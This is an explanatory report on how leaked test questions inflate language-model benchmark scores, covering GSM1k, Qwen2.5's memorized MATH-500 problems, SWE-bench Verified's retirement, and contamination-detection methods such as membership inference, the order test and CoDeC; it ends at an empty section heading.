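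Spiesberger and colleagues describe benchmark gains as "confounded", meaning that scores combine general improvement with the effect of training on material equivalent to the test. They do not regard the progress of language models as an illusion, and their experiments support this view. The fine-tuned models became better at murder mysteries they had never seen, but someone who took the higher MuSR score as a measure of general reasoning could easily overestimate the improvement. Subtracting the same 10 to 11 points from other scores would not correct them, because the same kind of training had no effect on ZebraLogic scores and may have made Olmo 3 better at programming.

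## Fresh questions for mathematics and programming benchmarks

Outsiders can test a commercial model with questions written after its developer collected the training data, since they cannot train it with and without leaked questions to measure inflation directly. If the model does worse on the new questions than on equally hard ones from an old test, leaks probably raised its old score. In 2024, some models scored up to 8 points lower on new school-level mathematics problems than on old ones, while the leading models scored about the same on both. Some programming tests showed larger drops. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of software engineering, partly because leading models could recite some of its solutions.

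### Twin tests and date splits

A twin test is a newly written set of questions that imitates an old benchmark in style and difficulty. A date split uses questions with known publication dates, such as those from programming contests, and compares the ones from before and after a model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. If the old and new questions are equally hard, and a leak helps only with the leaked questions, then

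drop = accuracy on old questions − accuracy on new questions = c × (accuracy on leaked questions − b),

where c is again the share of old questions that leaked and b the model's accuracy on them without the leak. The drop then equals the inflation. Unlike deleting the leaked questions, this works even if they were easier than the rest, because the new questions match the old test as a whole.

Unequal difficulty is the main problem with both comparisons. If the new questions are 5 points harder, a model that never saw the old ones will still score 5 points lower on them. Date splits are also unreliable because many developers don't publish a cutoff, or they continue to train a model after the stated date. Some of the "new" questions may have been in the training data, which makes the drop too small. A new question can also have an older semantic duplicate, as most CodeForces problems did in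 Olmo 3's training data.

Neither comparison detects task exposure, which helps with old and new questions alike.

### GSM1k, a new twin of GSM8K

OpenAI published GSM8K's school-level math problems in 2021. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar set of new problems called GSM1k, which the company Scale AI paid people about $180,000 to write and check. The writers were not allowed to use language models. Each saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that needed a similar number of steps. Other workers then solved the new problems without seeing the writers' answers, and the researchers discarded any problem where the two people's answers differed.

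After a further audit, 1,375 of the original 2,108 problems remained. Language models tend to do worse with larger numbers, so Zhang and colleagues removed another 170 to make the sizes of the answers match GSM8K's, which left 1,205.

They then checked whether people could tell the two sets apart. Nineteen people tried to pick out one GSM1k problem among four GSM8K problems and succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Fourteen others solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. With so few people, this check could miss a modest difference in difficulty, but the results don't suggest that the new problems were harder. The researchers also tested two models trained on data from before 2021. One, GPT-2, solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either set, so its scores could hardly have shown a difference.

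The table gives results for some of the more than 60 models they tested.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 |
| Phi-3 Medium (128k) | 86.9% | 82.5% | 4.4 |
| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | 87.2% | 84.6% | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 |
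| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.7% | 83.5% | −3.8 |

Chance could change each drop by 1 or 2 points. Drops were common across model sizes in Microsoft's Phi family and among models from the French company Mistral. The leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or no drop. Several did slightly better on GSM1k, which suggests that it was a little easier and that the true inflation was a little larger than the drops.

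Even the models with large drops could solve many new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still got half of GSM1k right, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has more than 25 times as many parameters.

Some of the drops depended on the prompt. The standard prompt began with five solved examples from GSM8K's practice questions, and the grader took the last number in the reply as the answer. With this prompt, DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL scored 18.7% on GSM8K and 3 points higher on GSM1k. With a second prompt, which used other examples and a different answer format, it scored 76.0% on GSM8K and 6.4 points lower on GSM1k. The first pair of scores probably reflects trouble with the format more than mathematical ability. The second prompt also shrank Llama 3 8B Instruct's drop from 6.2 to 2.3 points, but the pattern across model families stayed similar.

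To see whether leaks had caused the drops, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K, since training on a text raises its probability. They added up the log-probabilities of each problem's tokens and divided by the number of characters. Models that assigned GSM8K a higher probability tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the models identically and 0 that they were unrelated. (The abstract gives 0.36 as the square of the correlation.) Each extra point of drop went with an increase of 0.012 in log-probability per character, which makes a 200-character problem about 11 times as probable.

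The relationship was weak, and some models did not fit it at all. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but assigned the test a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it using a second model that graded solution steps, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that those grades passed on information about GSM8K's solutions. Developers may also have caused drops without a leak by collecting training problems that resembled GSM8K or by choosing the version of a model that scored best on it.

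### Why a leaked test may show no drop

Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons why the leading models' scores did not drop. The developers may have removed test questions from the training data more carefully, or the models may have been able to solve new problems of this difficulty whether or not they had seen GSM8K. The researchers favor the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone.

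Suppose that half of a test leaked to three models, and that each answers 96% of the leaked questions correctly.

| | Accuracy without the leak (b) | Score on the old test | Score on the twin | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 50% | 73% | 50% | 23 points |
| Better model | 80% | 88% | 80% | 8 points |
| Strong model | 94% | 95% | 94% | 1 point |

The same leak adds 23 points to the weak model's score but only 1 to the strong model's, because the strong model could already solve nearly all the questions. A 1-point drop on a new, matching benchmark the size of GSM1k would be too small to distinguish reliably from chance.

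A leak had little effect on the Llemma models' scores. Their developers published the training data and found a small number of GSM8K problems in it, but Zhang and colleagues found that the models scored hardly any lower on fresh problems.

A small drop on fresh questions is therefore good evidence that a score is about right, but poor evidence that the training data was clean. This matters when the same developer reports a score on a harder test, because filters that missed the easy questions may have missed the hard ones too, and a leak can raise the score much more on those.

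### Truncated problems and Qwen2.5

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, looked for leaks by giving models only the beginning of a problem. They compared Qwen2.5, a family of open models from September 2024, with Llama 3.1 8B. One problem in MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B, given only these words, wrote the rest of the question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama continued with a different question.

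The table shows how often each model completed a problem word for word after seeing the first 60% of it.

| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

AMC, like AIME, is an American school competition. Qwen could complete many problems from before its release but none from the two tests that came out afterward. Given only the first 40% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 39.2% of the problems exactly, while Llama completed 0.6%. Llama is a useful comparison because a model can predict some endings without having seen the problem. For example, when the models saw 80% of each AIME 2025 problem, Qwen completed 5 of the 30 and Llama completed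 3, although neither could have seen them in training.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given only 60% of the text, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, the rates were 2.0% and 1.0%. A model cannot work out a problem's missing conditions from mathematical skill alone, so Qwen must have seen many of the MATH-500 problems in training. Its answers often included a full chain of reasoning, and Wu and colleagues suspect that the training data also contained worked solutions.

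These results show a leak but don't measure how much it inflated Qwen2.5's MATH-500 score. The model also did well on complete problems from AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench, so it could probably have solved many MATH-500 problems without having seen them.

### Why random rewards seemed to work

The leak also affected research on training methods. Reinforcement learning on math problems usually rewards solutions with correct answers, but other researchers had found that Qwen2.5 improved on MATH-500 even when rewards were random. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, giving each solution a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, so the rewards contained no information about which solutions were right. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy still rose noticeably, but Llama's did not.

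Much of the apparent gain only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to the score it could already reach with plain-text prompts. The model scored far lower when the prompts used a chat template, the fixed layout that marks the turns of a conversation.

Wu and colleagues attribute the rest to how the training algorithm limits each update. The algorithm defines a band from 20% below a token's old probability to 20% above it. With random rewards, the upward and downward pushes on the token's new probability cancel out on average while it is inside the band. When it is outside, the limit removes the pushes that would take it further away but keeps those that bring it back.

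For a token with a probability of 0.5, the band runs from 0.4 to 0.6, so corrections can work in both directions. For a token with a probability of 0.85, it runs from 0.68 to 1.02. The token's probability can't exceed 1, so it never gets a downward correction and tends to rise. Random rewards can thus make a model more likely to give answers it already favored, which improves its accuracy if it has memorized the right ones.

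To test this on clean questions, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions with 5 steps or 700 with 10, and tested it on 300 others of the same length. Many answers had long decimals, so they gave partial credit for an answer x close to the correct value y:

reward = 1 − ½ min(|x − y|, 1) − ½ min(|x − y| / |y|, 1).

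A tiny constant added to |y| avoids division by zero. For example, an answer of 50.4 when the correct value is 50 earns 1 − 0.2 − 0.004 = 0.796. With these rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought at most small gains, which faded when the expressions had 10 steps instead of 5.

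The new arithmetic test differs from MATH-500 in its scoring rule and in the skills it requires, since long calculations with decimals are unlike competition problems. The explanation based on probabilities also applies to any answer to which a model gives a high probability, whether it memorized the answer or can work it out easily. The experiment with random rewards is therefore weaker evidence of a leak than the truncated problems, but it is still a good reason to test a new training method on fresh questions and on more than one family of models.

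### Programming problems before and after the cutoff

Programming contests publish new, dated problems every week, which makes it easy to compare a model's results on problems from before and after its training cutoff. GPT-4's original training data ended in September 2021, and it did much worse on CodeForces problems published after that.

*Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) compares how GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo performed on 6,738 CodeForces problems from before their training cutoff and 1,378 from after it. The relationship between a problem's presence on GitHub and the models' success changed significantly at the cutoff. On Project Euler, a site of mathematical programming puzzles, neither model solved any problem published after the cutoff.

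Later problems might also have been harder, or had more tests to pass. The researchers found no sign that harder CodeForces problems had more tests after the cutoff, but they could not rule out other changes over time. They note that OpenAI kept fine-tuning the models, so some later problems could also have leaked into the training data, though probably not enough to explain the results.

*LiveCodeBench* (2024) added a useful control by testing many models on the same dated problems. Jain, Han and colleagues collected 511 problems from contests between May 2023 and May 2024, nearly all from the sites LeetCode and AtCoder. They used a model's release date when its developer had not published a training cutoff, a cautious choice because a model cannot have trained on problems that appeared after its release.

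DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 but almost none from September, the month DeepSeek's models came out. GPT-4o did worse on LeetCode problems from November 2023 onward, which matches its official cutoff. Codestral, a programming model from Mistral, fell from 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 to 28.3% on later ones.

Each month has about 18 LeetCode problems, so a monthly score near 50% has a standard error of about 12 points. Chance might explain much of Codestral's 8-point drop, but not DeepSeek's much larger one.

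Harder contests probably don't explain DeepSeek's results either. GPT-4 Turbo's training data ended in April 2023, before any of these problems appeared, so its scores should have fallen if LeetCode's problems had suddenly become much harder, but Jain and colleagues found no drastic change. DeepSeek's scores on AtCoder also stayed fairly stable, which suggests that its training data included many LeetCode problems but few from AtCoder.

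Developers later used training cutoffs to choose clean test questions. For *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI tested its models on CodeForces contests from December 2023 and 2024, after the cutoff for both pretraining and reinforcement learning. It also searched the training data for similar problems. GPT-4o reached a rating of 808, better than 11% of human competitors, while the reasoning model o1-preview reached 1258, better than 62%. Leaked contest problems therefore probably don't explain o1-preview's lead, though it may have been trained more on problems of this type.

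### How SWE-bench Verified works

Contest problems are short and self-contained, while most programmers work on large existing programs. SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests this kind of work with tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, such as the web framework Django. Each task starts from a real issue, meaning a bug report or feature request, that the project's developers had already resolved. The benchmark uses their code change as the reference solution.

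The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix. It then has to change the code without seeing the tests used to grade the result. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Others already pass and must still pass afterward, to show that the change has not broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

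Many of the original tasks had vague descriptions or unfair tests. In 2024, OpenAI had experienced programmers review 1,699 of them, with three people checking each one, and published 500 of the better tasks as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon reported scores on it with nearly every major model release. But the issues, fixes and surrounding code were all public, so a model trained on GitHub could easily have seen the answers.

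### Naming the faulty file without seeing the code

Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic a project's name and the text of an issue, but none of the code, and asked them to name a file that the real fix had changed. The averages in the table come from the ten models' individual scores. The last column leaves out issues that mentioned file paths or import statements.

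| Issues | OpenAI o3 | Claude 4 Opus | Average of ten models | Average without file hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 73% | 67% | 59% |
| Other SWE-bench issues | 69% | 71% | 64% | 57% |
| Newer issues, mostly from after SWE-bench, same 12 projects | 59% | 56% | 50% | 39% |
| Issues from seven other popular projects | 55% | 56% | 50% | 37% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had memorized particular issues and were biased toward the 12 projects. The evidence for memorized issues is better. If the models knew the 12 projects especially well, they should have done better on newer issues from those projects than on issues from other popular projects, but on average they did not.

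Models' higher scores on Verified than on other SWE-bench issues are also weak evidence of a leak, because reviewers selected the Verified tasks partly for their clear descriptions, which make the right file easier to guess. The drop from other SWE-bench issues to newer ones is more informative, since neither group went through that selection. It averaged 14 points, or 18 without file hints. This drop could understate the effect of a leak if some of the newer issues were also in the models' training data, or overstate it if the right files for the newer issues were harder to find.

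Liang and colleagues then gave models the lines of code just before each change and asked them to continue. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of the Verified tasks, and o3-mini did so in 11.7%. Some fixes are only a line or two long, so a good programmer could guess a few of them.

In a third test, the models had to rewrite whole functions that had been removed from a file. On Verified tasks, 34.9% of the five-token sequences in Claude 4 Opus's code matched the real solution, compared with 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects. None of these tests measures how much the leak raised the models' scores, because finding a file or recalling part of a function is not the same as fixing an issue.

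### Why OpenAI stopped using the benchmark

By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. Its reasons were that models had seen some of the solutions and that many tests rejected correct work.

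To look for leaks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the reference solution and could have given it away, so another model checked the strongest cases for hints. All three tested models could reproduce details of some tasks. Given only the number of a Django task, Gemini described the issue and wrote out the exact change to a pattern that checks usernames. Claude quoted a comment from the original code word for word.

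Some of the examples are less clear. GPT-5.2 received a hint that Django shouldn't query its database when a username is missing, and a programmer could guess most of the fix from that. But the model also added a check for a missing password, which was in the real solution but not in the hint. OpenAI published examples without saying how many tasks leaked, so we can't get a value for c from its results. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes a similar test in which human experts reveal an issue piece by piece and check whether the model supplies details they haven't yet revealed.

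OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced programmers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 tasks, which is 59.4% of those audited and 16.4% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks, so the total could be higher.

Most of the flawed tasks had tests that checked for details missing from the issue. For example, one required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. Another task described one bug, but its tests also checked the fixes for two others.

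These flaws lower the score of a model that was not trained on the solutions, but they also increase the advantage a model gets from a leak. A model that has memorized the name `get_annotation` can pass a test that a better programmer would fail. On such tasks b is close to zero, so nearly every success that depends on memory counts as inflation. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the issue did not specify, and the model recalled it from Django's release notes. If all 31 successes were due to its training data, they added 6.2 points to its score.

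### What replaced SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks and showed fewer signs of leakage. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation after an audit suggested that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If so, solving every sound task would give a score of only about 70%, so at least 10 points of the top score must have come from broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks had tests too weak to reject an incomplete fix, which can inflate a score even without leakage.

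Epoch AI now labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish audit and leakage-check results, list any hidden requirements in its tests, and report a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks.

No single benchmark has replaced SWE-bench Verified, but several newer ones use tasks whose solutions were never public. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) presents 100 tasks in 87 open-source projects. The code is public, but experienced programmers wrote new change requests for it and kept their solutions secret. The typical request is about 150 words long and requires changing 471 lines. To avoid the flaws of earlier tests, Pigott checked that each reference solution earned full marks and that unchanged code earned none. Nearly half of the tasks also come with other correct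 solutions or deliberately bad ones, which the grader must judge correctly.

| Model | Score in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Grok 4.6 | 32–34% |

The gap between the top two could be due to chance. These scores also can't be compared with the 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified to estimate inflation, because Pigott gave partial credit and chose new tasks that were difficult for current models.

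Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) goes further by using private code licensed from companies, so neither the solutions nor the surrounding programs are on the public web. The best system in September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 running in Anthropic's Claude Code, completed 38.8% of its attempts. But the benchmark has only ten tasks, and repeating them many times does not make them more representative of programming work in general.

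Keeping questions secret prevents outsiders from checking them for errors. Pigott published 24 of the 100 tasks and held back the other 76. Secrecy also protects questions only in part, because anyone who tests a commercial model has to send the questions to its developer's servers. Zhang and colleagues had to do this with GSM1k. They thought developers were unlikely to train on such queries, but set aside a few extra problems that no model had received, in case the rest leaked.

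## Ways to detect contamination

Most benchmarks are public, so investigators often have to check whether a model has trained on one. Evidence can come from the training data, the probabilities the model gives to text, or its answers alone. Searching the training data finds exact copies but misses most rewordings. Methods that need only the model have done very well in some experiments and poorly in more realistic ones. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) reports that three of these methods, tested on 25 models, gave the right verdict in only 201 of 335 cases (60%).

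### Matching words and characters in the training data

A developer can search the training data for long runs of words or characters that also appear in test questions. For GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words. For GPT-4 in 2023, it removed spaces and symbols, picked three random stretches of 50 characters from each question, and searched the training data for any of them.

Both rules depend on a leaked question keeping most of its wording. An invented example is "A floor has 84 tiles in rows of 7. A builder lifts out every third row. How many tiles are left?" This question has 21 words, or 73 characters without spaces and punctuation.

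| Text in the training data | Longest shared run of words | Longest shared run of characters | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 21 | 73 | Both rules |
| "A floor has 84 tiles in rows of 7. A builder takes away every third row. How many tiles remain?" | 11 | 33 | Neither |
| "An orchard's 84 trees stand 7 to a row. Frost kills rows 3, 6, 9 and 12. How many trees survive?" | 2 | 8 | Neither |

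Changing "lifts out" to "takes away" would have been enough to escape both rules. A rule that looked for runs of 8 words would catch the second text, but shorter runs also turn up in unrelated documents. A translated question shares almost no words with the original, a problem that *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) studies with Arabic text. Searching by meaning, as researchers did with Olmo 3's data, finds many more rewordings, but someone then has to judge whether each match is the same problem.

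A match can also be harmless. The reading test SQuAD takes its passages from Wikipedia, so a search will find them in almost any large training set, even one that contains none of the questions. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) gives this as an example of a false alarm. Al-Lawati and colleagues note that the check for GPT-3 flagged over 90% of the questions in some benchmarks, and false alarms may be part of the reason.

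### Canary strings

A canary string is a unique marker that a benchmark's makers put in their test files. BIG-bench, a 2022 collection of more than 200 tasks, uses a sentence asking developers not to train on the data, followed by a random identifier of 32 hexadecimal digits. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible identifiers, so a model that can complete the right one has almost certainly seen it in training. Developers can also search for the marker and discard every document that contains it.

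A canary string works only if it stays with the test questions. Someone who copies or rewords a single question in a forum post will usually leave the string out. A model might also have learned the string from a web page about canary strings, without seeing any of the test. The string keeps test questions out of the training data only if developers look for it. OpenAI left BIG-bench out of its reported results for GPT-4 after finding that parts of it had got into the training data.

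### Membership inference

Membership inference methods estimate whether a given text was in a model's training data. Training raises the probability of the text it uses, so the simplest method averages the log-probabilities of all the tokens and treats a high value as a sign of familiarity. Min-K% Prob, a popular refinement, averages only the least likely ones:

score = (1/n) Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

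where the sum runs over the n tokens that make up the least likely k% of the text. The idea is that an unseen text usually contains a few surprising words, which a model finds less surprising if it has trained on them. Suppose a text has ten tokens and k is 20, so that only two tokens count. If each has a probability of 1%, the score is −4.6. If training has raised their probability to 10%, the score is −2.3. The investigator chooses a threshold and calls any text above it familiar.

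Researchers usually judge such methods by their AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen text from the training data gets a higher score than a randomly chosen text that wasn't in it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

Early membership inference results looked better than they were because the seen and unseen texts differed in other ways. The test set WikiMIA used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as seen texts and articles from after the start of 2023 as unseen ones. A classifier that looked only at which words an article contained, without using a language model, recognized 94.7% of the older articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the newer ones. That was far better than the best membership inference method. *SoK* (2024) reports strong mismatches of this kind in all six datasets it examined.

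*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison using Pythia, a family of open models whose developers shuffled the training data and saved copies of each model during training. The copy saved at step 97,000 had trained on the text from earlier steps but not on text that first appeared later. Since the order was random, the two groups of text should have differed only in whether the model had trained on them, and classifiers that saw only the text did no better than guessing. Six membership inference methods also did no better than guessing. Across five model sizes, their AUC was between 48.7% and 51.3%, and Min-K% never got above 50.2%.

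*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two reasons for such results. Models are trained on most texts only once, among a huge number of others, so each text leaves little trace, and unseen texts share many phrases with seen ones. Leaked test questions may be easier to detect than ordinary web pages, because popular benchmarks often appear in many copies. Methods that use more computation do somewhat better. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained many additional models for comparison, but the AUC stayed below 70% in practical settings.

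Averaging a weak signal over many texts makes it easier to detect. Suppose seen texts score, on average, 0.1 standard deviations higher than unseen ones. This difference is far too small to classify a single text, but an average over 1,000 texts has a standard error of about 0.03 standard deviations, so a difference of 0.1 would stand out. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, conclude that membership inference works on language models only when the investigator tests multiple documents together.

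LLM Dataset Inference, one of the methods that Zarzecki and colleagues tested, does this by combining several membership scores and comparing the suspect texts with similar ones that the model has certainly not seen. It was right in 28 of 32 cases on data where the seen and unseen parts were well matched, but it did worse on real benchmarks. The open model OLMo 2 had trained on the practice questions of GSM8K but not on those of MMLU or the reading test DROP, yet the method flagged all three at every model size. The false positives apparently arose because a benchmark's practice and test questions can differ in difficulty or style.

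Another method, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, has a language model write the unseen texts for the comparison. When the model had 2,000 documents to learn from, about as many as a typical benchmark provides, the method was right in only 12 of 32 cases, because the generated texts were so easy to tell from real ones that this difference hid any sign of training. With far more data, the method was right in 23 cases.

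### The order test

Oren and colleagues devised a test with a known rate of false alarms. A benchmark's makers publish the questions in a particular order, which usually has no meaning. A model that has never seen the file should therefore not favor that order over any other, while one that has trained on it may have learned which question follows which. The investigator joins all the questions into one long text, finds its log-probability, and does the same for many random shuffles. The p-value is

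p = (number of shuffles more probable than the published order + 1) / (number of shuffles + 1).

Suppose the published order is more probable than each of 99 shuffles. Then p = (0 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 1/100. If the model had never seen the file, the published order would be one of 100 random orders, with a 1 in 100 chance of being the most probable. If three shuffles had been more probable than the published order, p would be 4/100.

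With 99 shuffles, p cannot be lower than 1/100, and reaching one in a billion would take about a billion shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore also developed a faster version, which divides the questions into groups of neighbors, such as 50 groups of 20, and shuffles only within each group. For each group, the investigator subtracts the average log-probability of the shuffles from that of the published order. A t-test then checks whether these differences are above zero on average.

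The method was tested on a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on Wikipedia text and ten test sets, most with about 1,000 questions. The faster version detected all seven test sets that appeared 10 or more times in the training data, with p-values of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or less, but none of the three that appeared once. In a second experiment, detection became reliable at about four copies of a test set.

The test works only if the published order of the questions is arbitrary. If a file groups similar questions together, a model may assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one, even if it never trained on the file. Oren and colleagues excluded 14 of MMLU's 57 parts because the test had flagged them for models that could not have trained on them. They also applied the test to Llama 2, Mistral 7B and two older models, and found little sign of leaks on eight benchmarks. The lowest p-value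 was 0.001, for Mistral on a set of science questions, which is only borderline evidence given that they ran about 30 tests.

*MEGAVERSE* (2023) used the same test on multilingual benchmarks and flagged every model except the base version of Gemma. Some of these results may be false alarms, because one of the flagged benchmarks, XQuAD, has several questions about each passage. Even an uncontaminated model could assign a higher probability to an order that keeps those questions together.

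The order test can also miss a real leak because it detects only word-for-word copies in the published order. It would not detect reworded questions or ones that a developer had shuffled before training. The test requires log-probabilities, which many companies no longer provide for their models.

### CoDeC and the effect of examples on confidence

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, ICLR 2026) presents CoDeC, a method that measures how a model's confidence in predicting a question's text changes when the prompt also contains another question from the same dataset. If the model hasn't trained on the dataset, the extra question shows it the format, style and vocabulary, so it usually predicts the text better. If the model has trained on the dataset, it has already learned these, and the extra question may disrupt its recall of the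 exact wording.

For each question x, the investigator calculates

Δ(x) = average log-probability with the extra question − average log-probability without it.

The CoDeC score is the percentage of questions for which Δ is negative. For example, if the extra text lowers the model's confidence on 410 of 500 questions, the score is 82%. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning. They recommend comparing several models on the same dataset because, although most unseen datasets score below 20%, very diverse ones can reach 60%. About 100 questions are enough for a stable score.

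On 13 open models with known training data, CoDeC separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 78.5% for Min-K%. These scores are for classifying whole datasets, not individual questions. The two kinds of dataset also differed a great deal, since the seen ones came from the models' training collections, while the unseen ones included newer benchmarks, news and websites.

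In a harder test of CoDeC, Zarzecki and colleagues split each of four datasets into a part that the models had trained on and a similar part that they had not. CoDeC flagged both parts every time, so it was right in half of the cases. Zawalski and colleagues' own results suggest why. After they fine-tuned a model on part of MMLU, its CoDeC score was also high on MMLU questions it had not seen. CoDeC therefore detects familiarity with a kind of text, and a high score does not show that particular questions leaked.

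### Completion tests

An investigator who can see only a model's answers can give it the beginning of a test question and check whether it completes the rest. Qwen2.5's completions of MATH-500 problems were persuasive evidence of contamination because Llama could complete so few of them. But this test misses much contamination, because a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it.

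Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, gave 11 open models the first 50 tokens of various documents and measured how much of the next 50 they reproduced. On average, this measure separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 73%. For two OLMo models, the AUC was 53% and 54%, hardly better than guessing.

A method adapted from CoDeC gave better results. It asks the model for only the next token at up to 16 places in a document, once with similar documents in the prompt and once without, and counts how often the extra text turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. In an example that used many more than 16 places, the small model Pythia-410M was tested on a patent it had trained on, and the extra text made 11 correct predictions wrong and 2 wrong predictions correct. For a patent from after its training, the extra text made 1 correct prediction wrong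 and 10 wrong predictions correct. The AUC averaged 95% over the 11 models, although here too the seen and unseen datasets may have differed in other ways.

The method was much less useful on five newer models. It requires a model to continue a text from the middle, but Lau and colleagues found that 93% of the outputs Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced without the extra text were replies to a user. Kimi-K2.6 and two DeepSeek models did continue the text, but their results on older, widely published datasets were close to those on datasets from 2026. A highly capable model predicts so much ordinary text correctly that the extra text can change few of its predictions.

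### Comparing scores with a reference test

Twin tests and date splits use new questions to look for inflated scores. ConStat, which Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev introduced in 2024, also uses the scores of other models. The investigator gives a group of other models both the benchmark and a reference test, then estimates what benchmark score normally goes with each reference score. The reference test can be a reworded version of the benchmark, a set of similar new questions, or another benchmark for the same task.

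Suppose models that score 60% on the reference test usually score 64% on the benchmark. If the suspect model scores 60% on the reference test and 75% on the benchmark, its benchmark score is 11 points higher than expected. A statistical test then shows whether chance could explain the excess. Comparing the model with others corrects for a difference in difficulty between the two tests. But if the other models also trained on the benchmark, the expected score will be too high and the estimate of inflation too low.

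The choice of reference test matters even more. Chai and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on data that included three copies of some benchmark questions and compared it with a version that had not been trained on them.

| Relation of the test to the leaked questions | MMLU, clean | MMLU, contaminated | TruthfulQA, clean | TruthfulQA, contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same questions | 45% | 89% | 29% | 98% |
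| Same questions, reworded | 43% | 88% | 25% | 97% |
| Other questions from the benchmark | 41% | 48% | 27% | 86% |

A reworded version of MMLU would not have revealed the contamination, because the contaminated model scored 88% on that too. Testing the model on other MMLU questions would have revealed most of the inflation. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, most of the inflation would have remained even with new questions of the same type, so an investigator would have needed a different benchmark.

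### Whether rewording and reinforcement learning hide a leak

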